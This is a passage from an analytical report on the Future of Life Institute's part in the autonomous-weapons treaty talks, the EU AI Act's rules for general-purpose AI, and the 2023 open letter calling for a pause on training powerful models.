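Machines that pick their own victims, the film's central element, are still rare. NPR reported in November 2026 that people still controlled the drones killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, though very remotely. In an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists said that drones able to strike independently had appeared in a few conflicts but were not yet widespread. The film has therefore been more accurate about how cheap and common killer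 drones would become than about who would control them.

### How one country can block a treaty

States adopted the CCW in 1980 as a framework to which they could add protocols, each restricting one kind of weapon. One protocol covers blinding lasers, and the most recent, from 2003, covers explosives left behind after a war. States decide by consensus, so in practice any country can veto a decision.

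Governments began discussing autonomous weapons there in 2014. In 2023 they told a group of experts to "consider and formulate" elements of a possible instrument, a deliberately vague term that can mean anything from a treaty to voluntary guidelines. They did not settle whether it would be binding.

Campaigners also turned to the UN General Assembly, where each member state has one vote and none has a veto. Its resolutions are not binding, but it can start treaty negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the nuclear ban that FLI supported in 2017. The Assembly also includes dozens of countries that never joined the CCW. In 2023, Austria led its first resolution on autonomous weapons. The table gives the votes in the First Committee, which handles disarmament.

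| Year | Main request | Yes | No | Abstained | US vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report by the UN secretary-general | 164 | 5 | 8 | Yes |
| 2024 | Consultations in New York | 161 | 3 | 13 | Yes |
| 2025 | Completion of the elements, with a view to negotiations | 156 | 5 | 8 | No |
| 2026 | A move to negotiations in the CCW | 163 | 5 | 9 | No |

The number of votes in favor has barely changed in three years, but the requests have become more demanding, so keeping the same majority is an achievement. The main loss is the United States, which switched to voting no. The other countries that voted no in 2026 were Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

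Sympathetic governments also held regional conferences, which helped countries without disarmament specialists in Geneva work out a position. Costa Rica hosted Latin American and Caribbean states in February 2023. Meetings in Trinidad and Tobago, the Philippines and Sierra Leone followed, and in April 2024 more than 140 countries attended a conference in Vienna.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups launched in 2013, did much of the organizing around this process and tracks what each government supports. The Red Cross, whose formal role under the Geneva Conventions gives it more authority with governments than the coalition or FLI, supplied the most widely used outline for a treaty. FLI's part was smaller. Besides taking a policy position in 2020, it runs an information website and employs specialists such as Anna Hehir, its head of military AI governance. Jaan Tallinn, one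 of its directors, gave a keynote in Vienna.

FLI also paid for a survey, published in October 2026, in which 94% of British respondents supported an international treaty to control the use of AI weapons. Support was similarly strong in France and Germany. An earlier Ipsos survey across 28 countries also found broad opposition to fully autonomous weapons, so the finding of broad support for controls is credible. The 94% figure probably overstates how much people care, though, since respondents can support a treaty without giving anything up.

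### The road to November 2026

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations. The CCW's Review Conference, held every five years, was due that November. In early September the expert group finished its report, which the United States and Russia had weakened considerably. At the same meeting, more than 70 states signed joint statements saying they were ready to negotiate a binding instrument.

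On September 23 FLI cosponsored a forum in New York during the General Assembly's opening weeks. The other sponsors were Nigeria, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico, the Philippines, the UN human rights office, the Red Cross and The Elders, an FLI grantee. Austria's foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, and Nigeria's defense minister, Christopher Musa, spoke. Musa said rules must assure states that restraint will not undermine their security, which was perhaps the most useful point for persuading skeptics.

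In the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026), Hehir said that states had "already agreed by consensus to a draft text". This overstated the status of the September report, which states had not agreed to turn into law. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, was more careful at the forum, calling the report a floor to build on.

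Two proposals for a negotiating mandate followed in October. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador chairing the relevant committee, suggested 30 days over two years, ending with a draft in 2028.

### The Review Conference

The conference opened on Monday, November 16, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda, objecting to letting observers such as the European Union speak. Løvold (2026) had predicted this objection the day before in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*. Delegates got around the blocked agenda by meeting informally. The United States then proposed five more years of talks on voluntary guidelines.

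A large majority of states wanted more than that. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites The Guardian's count of more than 100 pushing for a new law. Only about a dozen states backed the one-year deadline.

Governments disagreed about whether new law is needed. The laws of war already require armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid excessive civilian harm. According to Jurist, Russia said these rules already covered autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Most participating governments replied that the existing laws were not written with automated targeting decisions in mind. It is also unclear who would be held responsible for an unlawful killing that no person had chosen.

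*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) records how the text changed. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that favors a treaty. His judgments are partisan, but his account fits the news reports. The table follows his sequence.

| Time | Proposal under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
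| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term few delegates understood |
| Friday night | An ordinary protocol, then an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
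| Saturday, 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions disappear |

By 2:00 a.m., supporters of a treaty had given up on a binding outcome, but Russia still refused to accept the word "negotiate". Its chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Delegates reached an agreement at about 4:30. The expert group will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

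Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules, along with Russia and the United States, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. Of these five, only Israel had voted against the UN resolution three weeks earlier. Voting for "negotiations on an instrument" evidently commits a government to much less than accepting a treaty, so the 163 votes exaggerate the support for binding law. Some of the keenest states also softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

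Nakamitsu called the outcome a "significant achievement", and the Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called it a step forward. They have a point, because the experts previously had only to list elements of an instrument and must now write one. But the same countries can veto the new text in 2028.

### FLI's response and the other routes

FLI reacted within hours with *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), in which Tegmark called the deal an "empty agreement" and urged frustrated states to take the issue to another assembly. He also said that "Slaughterbots are killing innocent civilians". Drones are killing civilians, but people still steer most of them, and FLI's 2015 letter did not count drones steered by people as autonomous weapons. Blurring the distinction makes the campaign sound more urgent, but it also helps opponents who say that nobody can define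 what a treaty would ban.

The General Assembly is the obvious alternative, because a majority there could open negotiations that no single country could stop. Willing states could also write a treaty outside the UN, as others did for land mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after the CCW had failed to agree on a full ban on either.

Either route would probably produce a treaty without the United States, Russia or Israel. That is a limited disadvantage, because a CCW protocol would also bind only the countries that joined it. Russia's veto protected it mainly from the political pressure that a new protocol would bring. Supporters of the land mine ban argue that such pressure works even on countries that haven't joined, and the United States followed much of that treaty for years without joining.

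But the pressure weakens when countries feel threatened. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the land mine treaty because of the danger from Russia. Autonomous weapons would also be harder to police than mines. In 2015 Russell described sentry robots in Korea that needed human approval to fire in one mode but not in another. An inspector could not tell which mode a robot's owner would use in a war.

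### How much of this is FLI's doing?

FLI joined a campaign that others had started. When the 2015 letter appeared, Stop Killer Robots was two years old, the Geneva talks had begun, and Russell had addressed a meeting of governments that April. The letter showed that the people building AI did not want these weapons, which the coalition could not easily have shown on its own. FLI deserves a good share of the credit for that, along with Russell and Walsh.

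There is much less evidence that the campaign influenced governments. By April 2018, nearly three years after the letter and five months after the first film, 26 countries supported some kind of ban. The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* later listed 30, including China, which wanted to ban only the use of such weapons, not their development. The big rise in support for binding rules came after the Red Cross published its position in 2021, while Austria and its partners were organizing conferences and drone warfare was in the news every day. FLI took part in some of this but didn't lead it. The count of about 100 states also includes any state open to some kind of binding instrument, which is easier to support than a ban.

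Even FLI's best-known contribution has had a limited effect on how people talk about autonomous weapons. FLI calls them "Slaughterbots", but NPR and the Associated Press used the coalition's term, "killer robots", when reporting from Geneva in 2026.

Without FLI, the diplomacy would probably have reached much the same point, perhaps with less attention from scientists and the public. Nobody seems to have systematically asked diplomats from countries that changed their position whether a letter, film or briefing from FLI influenced the change. The letter, the first film and the pledge all came before Buterin's gift, when FLI had little money. The gift has since paid for specialist staff, more films and co-sponsorship of events like the one in New York, but it is harder to identify anything these have changed.

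## Did the institute bring general-purpose AI into the EU AI Act?

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Since August 2025 it has imposed duties on companies that make general-purpose AI, the Act's term for models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots. The first draft contained no such duties. FLI raised the problem in August 2021, 15 months before ChatGPT came out, and deserves some credit for getting lawmakers to consider it early. But other groups and several politicians wanted similar rules, and ChatGPT's release did more than any campaigner to make the issue urgent. The final rules are also weaker than FLI wanted.

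### The gap in the first draft

The European Commission drafts EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, then each agree on their own version. Negotiators from all three work out a final text in closed meetings called trilogues.

The Commission's draft of April 2021 sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. It banned a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their trustworthiness, and classed others as high-risk, including some in hiring, education and policing. Anyone selling a high-risk system would have to carry out a "conformity assessment", a check that the system met standards for things such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Most other systems faced light rules or none.

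A model with no particular purpose did not fit into this scheme. Schyns (2023), in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, found Council minutes in which the Commission explained that it had seen no need to define general-purpose AI "as only high-risk use is regulated". There was some logic to this, since the same model can be used to write a poem or reject a job applicant, and only the second use can keep someone from getting a job.

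Suppose a large American company sells access to a language model, and a ten-person firm in Ghent uses it to build a tool that ranks job applications. Hiring is a high-risk use, so the firm has to show that the tool is accurate and that the data behind it is suitable. But the firm has never seen the model's training data and can't inspect the model. The American company has this information but doesn't have to share it, because it sold a model with no stated purpose. If the model is biased against Muslims, as researchers had found GPT-3 to be, hundreds of firms building on it would inherit the bias, and each would have to discover it separately.

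FLI made a similar point in its August 2021 comments to the Commission, where one of its ten recommendations was that companies assess the risks of all of a system's uses. Eryk (2021), in *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter*, gave the example of an AI system used in schools, which the draft would regulate when it assessed students but not when it recommended biased teaching materials. A much less sensible recommendation would have let an unelected body rewrite a law. According to *Literature note on Future of Life*, a summary of the submission, FLI wanted a new European AI board to be able to change the Act "on its own and without restrictions".

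### From exemption to obligation

The draft Act first mentioned general-purpose AI in order to exempt it. In November 2021 Slovenia, which drafted the Council's compromises because it held the rotating presidency, proposed that such systems should not count as "having an intended purpose within the meaning of this Regulation". Under this proposal, releasing one would not trigger any duties (Open Future, *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope*, 2021).

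The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022), published that March, used Slovenia's definition almost word for word and attached duties to it in three draft articles. The developer of a general-purpose system would have to meet the Act's standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and its other high-risk requirements "to the fullest extent possible". It would also have to assess foreseeable misuse and register the system in an EU database. An independent body would check the system before release. Companies that adapted a model for a high-risk use would also be responsible, so in the hiring example both the American company and the Ghent firm would have had duties.

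In May, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) followed with a shorter paper, *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022). It argued that unless the Act placed duties on the developers of general-purpose AI, nearly all of them American or Chinese, small European businesses would bear the cost of compliance. FLI took much of this argument from ALLAI, a group that works on responsible AI. The paper also covers bias, leaks of personal data and extremist content, but never mentions human extinction. These were good tactics, since European governments in 2022 cared a great deal about small businesses and hardly at all about superintelligence.

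That same month France, which had taken over the Council presidency, proposed the first real duties for general-purpose AI. Its text called for "proportionate and tailored" requirements before a general-purpose system went on sale (Council of the EU, 2022). These were lighter than the high-risk rules, and companies would check their own compliance. Some governments said the Act should not cover general-purpose AI at all.

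FLI may have influenced the French text, but the documents do not show it. FLI's March draft called its main provision "Article 4a", and in May FLI reported that the French were considering moving Slovenia's article to 4a. FLI was clearly following the negotiations closely. It could have suggested the number or heard about it.

Technology companies fought the proposal through the rest of 2022. Google complained to the Commission that it "completely shifts the burden" to the makers of general-purpose AI. Microsoft told the Czech presidency, which followed France's, that the Act needed no special section on general-purpose AI. The US government also sent the Czechs a paper warning that the duties would be "very burdensome". FLI answered in October with an open letter from ten civil society organizations, including the digital rights groups EDRi and Access Now. The signatories wanted developers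 and users to share responsibility based on their control and resources, according to Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022).

The Council mostly sided with the companies. The position it adopted in December 2022 kept general-purpose AI in the Act but left the Commission to work out the duties later. ChatGPT had come out about a week earlier, too late to make much difference. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* notes that earlier Czech drafts already included the plan to postpone the question.

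Parliament was still writing its version and could react. In March 2023 its two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed treating systems that write complex texts without human oversight as high-risk. After heavy lobbying, Parliament settled in June on a narrower provision, Article 28b. Makers of "foundation models", which others can adapt for many tasks, would have to show how they had dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights, the environment and democracy. Makers of models that generate content would also have to disclose that the content was machine-made and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

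FLI supported Article 28b's duties for foundation models but wanted them to cover all general-purpose AI. Brakel and Uuk (2023) pointed out in *FLI Position Paper* that the definition of a foundation model depended partly on how a company did business. By their reading, Anthropic's Claude would have been exempt because the company then sold it only as a standalone product. A developer could therefore avoid the duties by refusing to let European firms build on its model. This was a good objection, and the final Act avoids the problem.

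### The revolt of November 2023

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. France had high hopes for Mistral, a start-up founded that spring, and Germany for the company Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral, wrote that the proposed rules would effectively ban European language models. According to *Byte by byte* (2023), O also helped organize a letter from 150 European companies warning about the cost. The report came from Corporate Europe Observatory, the Brussels group that had published Schyns's work and that campaigns against corporate influence on the EU.

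FLI had tried to answer this argument in July by saying that investment, computing power and talent would decide the future of European AI, and that OpenAI had 25 times the advanced computing capacity of the United Kingdom. That is a fair explanation of why Europe was behind, but it does not address the worry that compliance would be much harder for a company like Mistral, which then had 18 employees, than for Google.

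The compromise reached in December gave most models light duties and reserved heavier duties for the most powerful. The three governments could accept this partly because few European models, if any, would fall into the upper group at first.

### What the Act requires

Every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, give firms building on the model the information they need, have a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. Companies that release a model under a free and open-source license are exempt from the first two duties for that model.

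Stricter rules apply to models that pose "systemic risk", meaning they are advanced enough that they could cause widespread harm to public safety, health, rights or society. Their makers must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. The makers must report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and hacking.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips running continuously, each doing a quadrillion operations per second, would pass this threshold in under twelve days. The threshold is a tenth of the one in a 2023 US executive order, since revoked. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, called it imperfect but the best method available. A company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though it is above the threshold,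 and the Commission can classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

The table compares the Act with FLI's requests of 2022 and 2023.

| FLI's request | Result |
|---|---|
| Cover general-purpose AI in the Act itself | Yes |
| Give duties to the original developer | Yes, but fewer than FLI proposed |
| Stop developers from escaping by forbidding high-risk uses | Yes, the duties apply whatever the terms of use |
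| Apply the same duties to all general-purpose AI | No, there are two levels |
| Require approval by an independent body | No |
| Make developers check who their customers are and how they use the model | No |
| Create a new EU agency | Partly, as an AI Office inside the Commission |

FLI had asked for mandatory independent approval in every paper from March 2022 onwards, so the refusal to require it was probably FLI's biggest loss. The proposal for customer checks failed even though, according to FLI, Microsoft and OpenAI both supported some version of them.

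In the hiring example, the American company now has to tell the Ghent firm what its model can and cannot do. The Ghent firm still has to do the conformity assessment and remains responsible for its tool. FLI had wanted the American company to share those obligations, but the Act mainly requires it to provide information.

Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) said lobbying had left general-purpose AI "largely exempted". This is a reasonable description of the rules for ordinary models but too harsh for the rules on systemic risk. In February 2023 the group had expected the trilogues to produce no strict duties.

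### How FLI lobbied in Brussels

FLI did this work with a small team. Mark Brakel led its European policy work, and Risto Uuk, who wrote the July 2023 paper with him, ran FLI's website and newsletter on the Act. In its EU Transparency Register statement, quoted by Longterm Wiki, FLI reported spending €446,619 on EU advocacy in 2024, including salaries and fees to the consultancy Dentons Global Advisors. That was less than 3% of FLI's total spending that year. The register listed six lobbyists, equal to 3.25 full-time jobs.

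The Future of Life Institute (FLI) spends far less on EU lobbying than technology companies do. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* puts the industry's spending at €151 million a year, more than 300 times FLI's. Meta alone spends over €10 million.

Companies also had far more meetings. By mid-January 2023, members of the European Parliament had reported 1,012 meetings with lobbyists about AI, according to Schyns. Google had 28, the European consumer organization BEUC 18 and EDRi 11. FLI was not among the ten most active lobbyists, each of which had at least nine. These counts are incomplete because most members did not have to report meetings, and their assistants, who do much of the drafting, never had to. Corporate Europe Observatory found that senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, 84 with industry and 12 with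 civil society.

Both sides proposed wording for the Act. FLI offered lawmakers draft articles with a justification under each. Meta sent governments a 134-page document that set its preferred wording beside the three institutions' texts. FLI could not match that amount of detail, but it had concentrated on general-purpose AI early, when a few pages of usable text could still have a large influence on the Act.

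FLI also built its own audience. In 2021 it set up a website with the text of the Act and news about it, and later added a tool that companies can use to check which duties apply to them. Its newsletter on the Act comes out every two weeks and has over 40,000 subscribers, according to *The AI Act* (Uuk, 2021), a sign-up page that FLI still updates. FLI's description of the newsletter as "the go-to resource for EU policymakers" is advertising, but 40,000 is a very large readership for news about one law.

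The site is mostly a neutral reference, which is why people use it. It probably gave FLI name recognition and contacts among officials who would not have opened a position paper, though its influence on any particular vote is hard to show. FLI also describes its aims more mildly there than elsewhere. The site lists one of FLI's two European priorities as promoting "the beneficial development of artificial intelligence". In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on a forum for effective altruists, FLI's EU team described the same priority as reducing the "(existential) risk" of increasingly powerful AI. Both descriptions are honest, but someone who read only the first could miss why FLI cared so much about general-purpose models.

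FLI also paid for other groups' work. In 2023 it gave €365,000 to The Future Society, which worked on the Act too, according to LobbyFacts' *The Future Society*. This was 18% of the group's budget. Only $35,000 appears in FLI's US tax return, so most of the money was probably paid another way, such as through a donor-advised fund. Corporate Europe Observatory used a Future Society report to describe the dangers of foundation models and to estimate that about ten companies would face the strictest rules then under discussion. FLI's influence in Brussels may therefore have been somewhat larger than its register entry suggests.

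### How much credit does FLI deserve?

The best evidence that FLI brought general-purpose AI into the Act is the timing. FLI was pressing the issue before the Council had mentioned general-purpose AI, and it published draft duties two months before the French presidency did. The release of ChatGPT can't have prompted the French text, which came out six months earlier.

However, FLI wasn't alone even then. In its 2022 papers, it credited Axel Voss, a German conservative member of the European Parliament, with first suggesting a version of its proposal. The Greens and the Left proposed going further by treating any system with indeterminate uses as high-risk. In April 2023, researchers from the AI Now Institute, Mozilla and elsewhere argued that the Act should cover the original developers of general-purpose AI, and 57 organizations and individuals signed in support, according to the Mozilla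 Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*. Some of these people disagreed with FLI about almost everything else, including whether to worry about human extinction.

It is also hard to find an official or lawmaker who credits FLI with a particular clause. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* reports that Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's main drafter at the Commission, blamed the arrival of ChatGPT for "enormous time pressure" and "apocalyptic scenarios". The article, which is hostile to the Act, mentions FLI's 2023 pause letter as part of the same alarm. If FLI influenced the final negotiations, the letter may have mattered as much as its papers on the Act.

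A match between FLI's requests and the final text is weak evidence of FLI's influence. For example, FLI asked in 2022 for the Act to protect AI developers under the EU's whistleblower law, and the Act now extends that law to people who report violations. But the addition was fairly obvious, and others could easily have thought of it.

The Act would very probably have covered general-purpose models without FLI. France had put them in the text, and after ChatGPT's release lawmakers could not easily have defended an AI law that left out the world's best-known AI product. In late 2022, when FLI and its allies were lobbying but ChatGPT had barely been released, the Council chose to postpone duties for these models, but a year later the duties were in the Act. FLI probably contributed most in 2021 and early 2022, when few organizations were working on the question, and its work may have made the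 eventual rules somewhat better prepared.

Corporate Europe Observatory argued in 2023 that concern over existential risk helped technology companies by letting them meet top politicians and make voluntary promises about the distant future while ignoring present harms. This may be true of the companies, but it poorly describes FLI's work in Brussels. FLI wanted binding duties, which Google and Microsoft opposed, and justified them largely by citing present harms.

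### The code, enforcement and delays

The Act states the duties for general-purpose models only in broad terms, and a code of practice fills in the details. Companies do not have to sign the code, but those that do can use it to show that they are obeying the Act. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, researchers and civil society, and the Commission published the final version in July 2025.

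FLI tried again to get independent checks through the code. In an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2025), it said the code should require assessment by qualified, independent third parties. It got part of what it asked for. Companies that sign the safety chapter must have outside evaluators test models with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. Most of the leading developers signed the code, but Meta, which had called a draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, refused. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, which quotes that paper, argues that the industry succeeded in weakening the code.

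The duties for new models took effect on August 2, 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission's power to enforce the duties began a year later, on August 2, 2026. Its AI Office can now demand information, test models and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Centre for Future Generations had warned that the Act could become a "paper tiger" because the authorities lacked the capacity to enforce it. The enforcement powers have applied for only four months, which is too short a time to tell whether the warning was right. In 2023, FLI had asked for an AI Office that would consult civil society about planned releases of more advanced systems. In November 2024 it also submitted comments on the panel of scientists that advises the office, according to its *Strengthening the European Union AI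 Act*.

The EU has loosened other parts of the Act through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. A round of talks collapsed in spring 2026, mainly over machinery and medical devices, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, but the institutions later agreed. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, due in August 2026, will now start on December 2, 2027, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring the high-risk systems they use into compliance. The duty to mark AI-generated content in a form that machines can detect moved to December 2, 2026.

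The delay has reversed the problem that FLI described in 2021. The American company in the hiring example has had duties since August 2025, while the firm in Ghent will have no high-risk duties until more than two years later. If the American company built the hiring tool itself, both the AI Office and national authorities could have a claim to supervise it. Council of the EU (2026), the governments' negotiating position, included new articles on how to divide that work.

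FLI's position on the delay is less clear than its position on the code. Its newsletter covered the failed talks by summarizing a Politico story. FLI also had less at stake than groups concerned mainly with discrimination or policing, because the new dates apply to high-risk systems and not to general-purpose models. When FLI registered its work on the Act in Germany in June 2024, it gave regulating general-purpose models as its only aim, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *EU-KI-Gesetz* (2024).

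## What was the institute's part in the 2023 pause letter?

In March 2023 FLI published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. FLI's staff wrote it, recruited the first signatories and ran the website where anyone else could sign. No company paused in response. But the letter brought FLI a lot of attention and made it easier for politicians to talk about slowing AI down, though the evidence is weaker for the larger effects FLI has claimed.

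### What FLI asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks before the letter became public. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include "all key actors". If companies could not arrange this quickly, the letter called for governments to impose a moratorium. FLI did not ask anyone to withdraw existing models or to stop AI research in general.

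During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outsiders would audit whether the labs followed them. The rules were meant to ensure that any system that met them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". FLI also quoted OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and replied, "That point is now."

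Two weeks later, the Future of Life Institute published *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), which made seven recommendations for what governments should do in the meantime.

| Subject | What governments should do |
|---|---|
| Audits | Require accredited outside auditors to certify high-risk and general-purpose systems before release |
| Computing power | Allow access to large amounts of it only after a risk assessment, and monitor its use in data centers |
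| Regulators | Set up national AI agencies that can demand impact assessments and enforce rules |
| Liability | Make developers of general-purpose AI pay for harm even if they were not careless |
| Leaks | Require hidden marks in models so that developers can trace stolen copies |
| Safety research | Spend more, and reserve at least 25% of any national AI lab's resources for technical safety |
| AI-generated content | Develop ways to show where content came from, and make chatbots disclose that they are not human |

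None of these demands depends on a pause, and FLI acknowledged that six months might not be enough to meet them all. It was already making one of them, for outside audits, in Brussels. To justify more research money, FLI cited an estimate that only about 100 people worldwide worked full-time on making AI safe, while private investment in AI had reached nearly $100 billion in 2022.

### Who wrote it, and who really signed

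Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) consulted the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits about the letter, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Everyone else first saw the letter when FLI asked them to sign. Tegmark helped lead the effort, but it is unclear who first proposed it.

FLI had verified the signatures on its 2015 letter about autonomous weapons, but its website let false ones onto the 2023 letter. Someone signed as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, so that he seemed to be asking his own company to stop. Others signed as Bill Gates, Xi Jinping and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun. According to *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, Aguirre told Gorrell that FLI had removed the Altman and Gates signatures and tightened its checks. Altman's name then reappeared,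 and the rapper Ja Rule's turned up near the top of the list. FLI stopped displaying new names until it could catch up.

FLI said that somebody had shared the letter on social media before the planned release, and that people had added names maliciously. That explains why FLI was unprepared, but not why it used such a weak signature form. In the thread *FLI open letter*, users of the forum LessWrong thought the letter's site was posting names immediately and deleting fakes when somebody noticed them. One had helped run an earlier petition whose organizers read each name before adding it, which delayed names by an hour or two. FLI later began verifying every new signatory, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

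FLI now puts the total number of signatures at 31,810. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reported more than 50,000 within two months, but that figure may include names FLI had not checked. In September 2023 FLI described the signatories as "more than 30,000 experts, researchers, industry figures and other leaders". That description was generous, since anyone could sign. FLI's early count was about 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors.

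### Why they signed

FLI had personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures weeks before it published the letter. Struckman and Kupiec, two MIT students, emailed 143 early signatories for a class paper and heard from 37. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the catastrophes that FLI warned about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Most wanted to get the attention of companies, regulators or the public, and they worried about problems like misinformation, fraud and lost jobs. Everyone who replied thought AI development was moving too fast, but the sample was small and self-selected.

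Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University and one of the best-known signatories, fits this pattern. He said at the time that "the letter isn't perfect, but the spirit is right". Six months later he complained that companies kept their training data secret and that language models still made things up. The signatures are therefore good evidence that many experts wanted AI to slow down, but much weaker evidence that they shared FLI's fear of losing control to machines.

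### Speculative dangers and present harms

Some of the angriest critics were researchers whose work FLI had cited. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had written a 2021 paper, known as "Stochastic Parrots", on the harms of ever larger language models. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* quoted Bender as saying that these harms were about things such as the concentration of power, damage to the environment and the spread of false information, and had never been about "too powerful AI". Mitchell told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

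In a joint statement, the four agreed with some of FLI's recommendations, including labels for synthetic media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them (Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and the exploitation of workers, according to a summary from Gebru's institute, DAIR (*Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*).

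Tegmark replied that a citation only meant "we claim they're endorsing that sentence" (Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). The citation does not meet that standard, because the sentence was about "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence", and Gebru said one of the paper's main points was that claiming such intelligence for language models is itself harmful (Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash*).

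FLI had a better answer on the substance. It had mentioned propaganda and job losses in the letter, opened its policy paper with misinformation and discrimination, and supported the EU AI Act, which covers many present harms. The two sides disagreed more about why governments should act than about what they should do. The difference in reasons still mattered, because lawmakers have limited time and the reasons they hear affect which rules they write first.

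### Could anyone have carried it out?

Fortune (2023) noted when the letter came out that FLI had not explained how anyone would verify a pause. In answer, FLI later proposed measuring the computation used to train a model, which roughly tracks how powerful the model is, and setting a limit. But OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation it used to train GPT-4, so FLI's policy paper had to use an outside estimate, which was about eight times the amount for the next closest model.

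If that estimate was right, the pause would at first have bound only OpenAI. Some LessWrong users thought this would make things worse, because OpenAI would lose the lead that might let it slow down later. Another expected that labs barred from building bigger models would look for cleverer methods, which could be more dangerous. Altman complained that FLI had left out "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). In April 2023 he also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so a promise to wait six months might have required little of the company, but it did not make one.

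Many critics asked about China. *Don't be fooled. The call to pause AI research is purely symbolic* predicted that an international agreement would take about a decade. FLI answered that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. That is plausible, but FLI had asked for a pause of at least six months, and it could have lasted longer because nobody knew how to prove a system safe beyond a reasonable doubt. FLI's main precedent was biology, where scientists halted some genetic experiments in the 1970s until they had agreed on safety rules at a conference in 1975. Those scientists worked mostly in universities and had much less money at stake.

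People building AI have since moved some way towards FLI's position. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. Stan reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) that they included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, according to Daily Sabah's *AI leaders call to slow development amid fears for humanity's future* (2026). But the employees also wrote that the world still lacks the technical and governance tools for a deliberate slowdown. FLI raised the worry early, but its critics were probably right that a verifiable pause was not possible in 2023.

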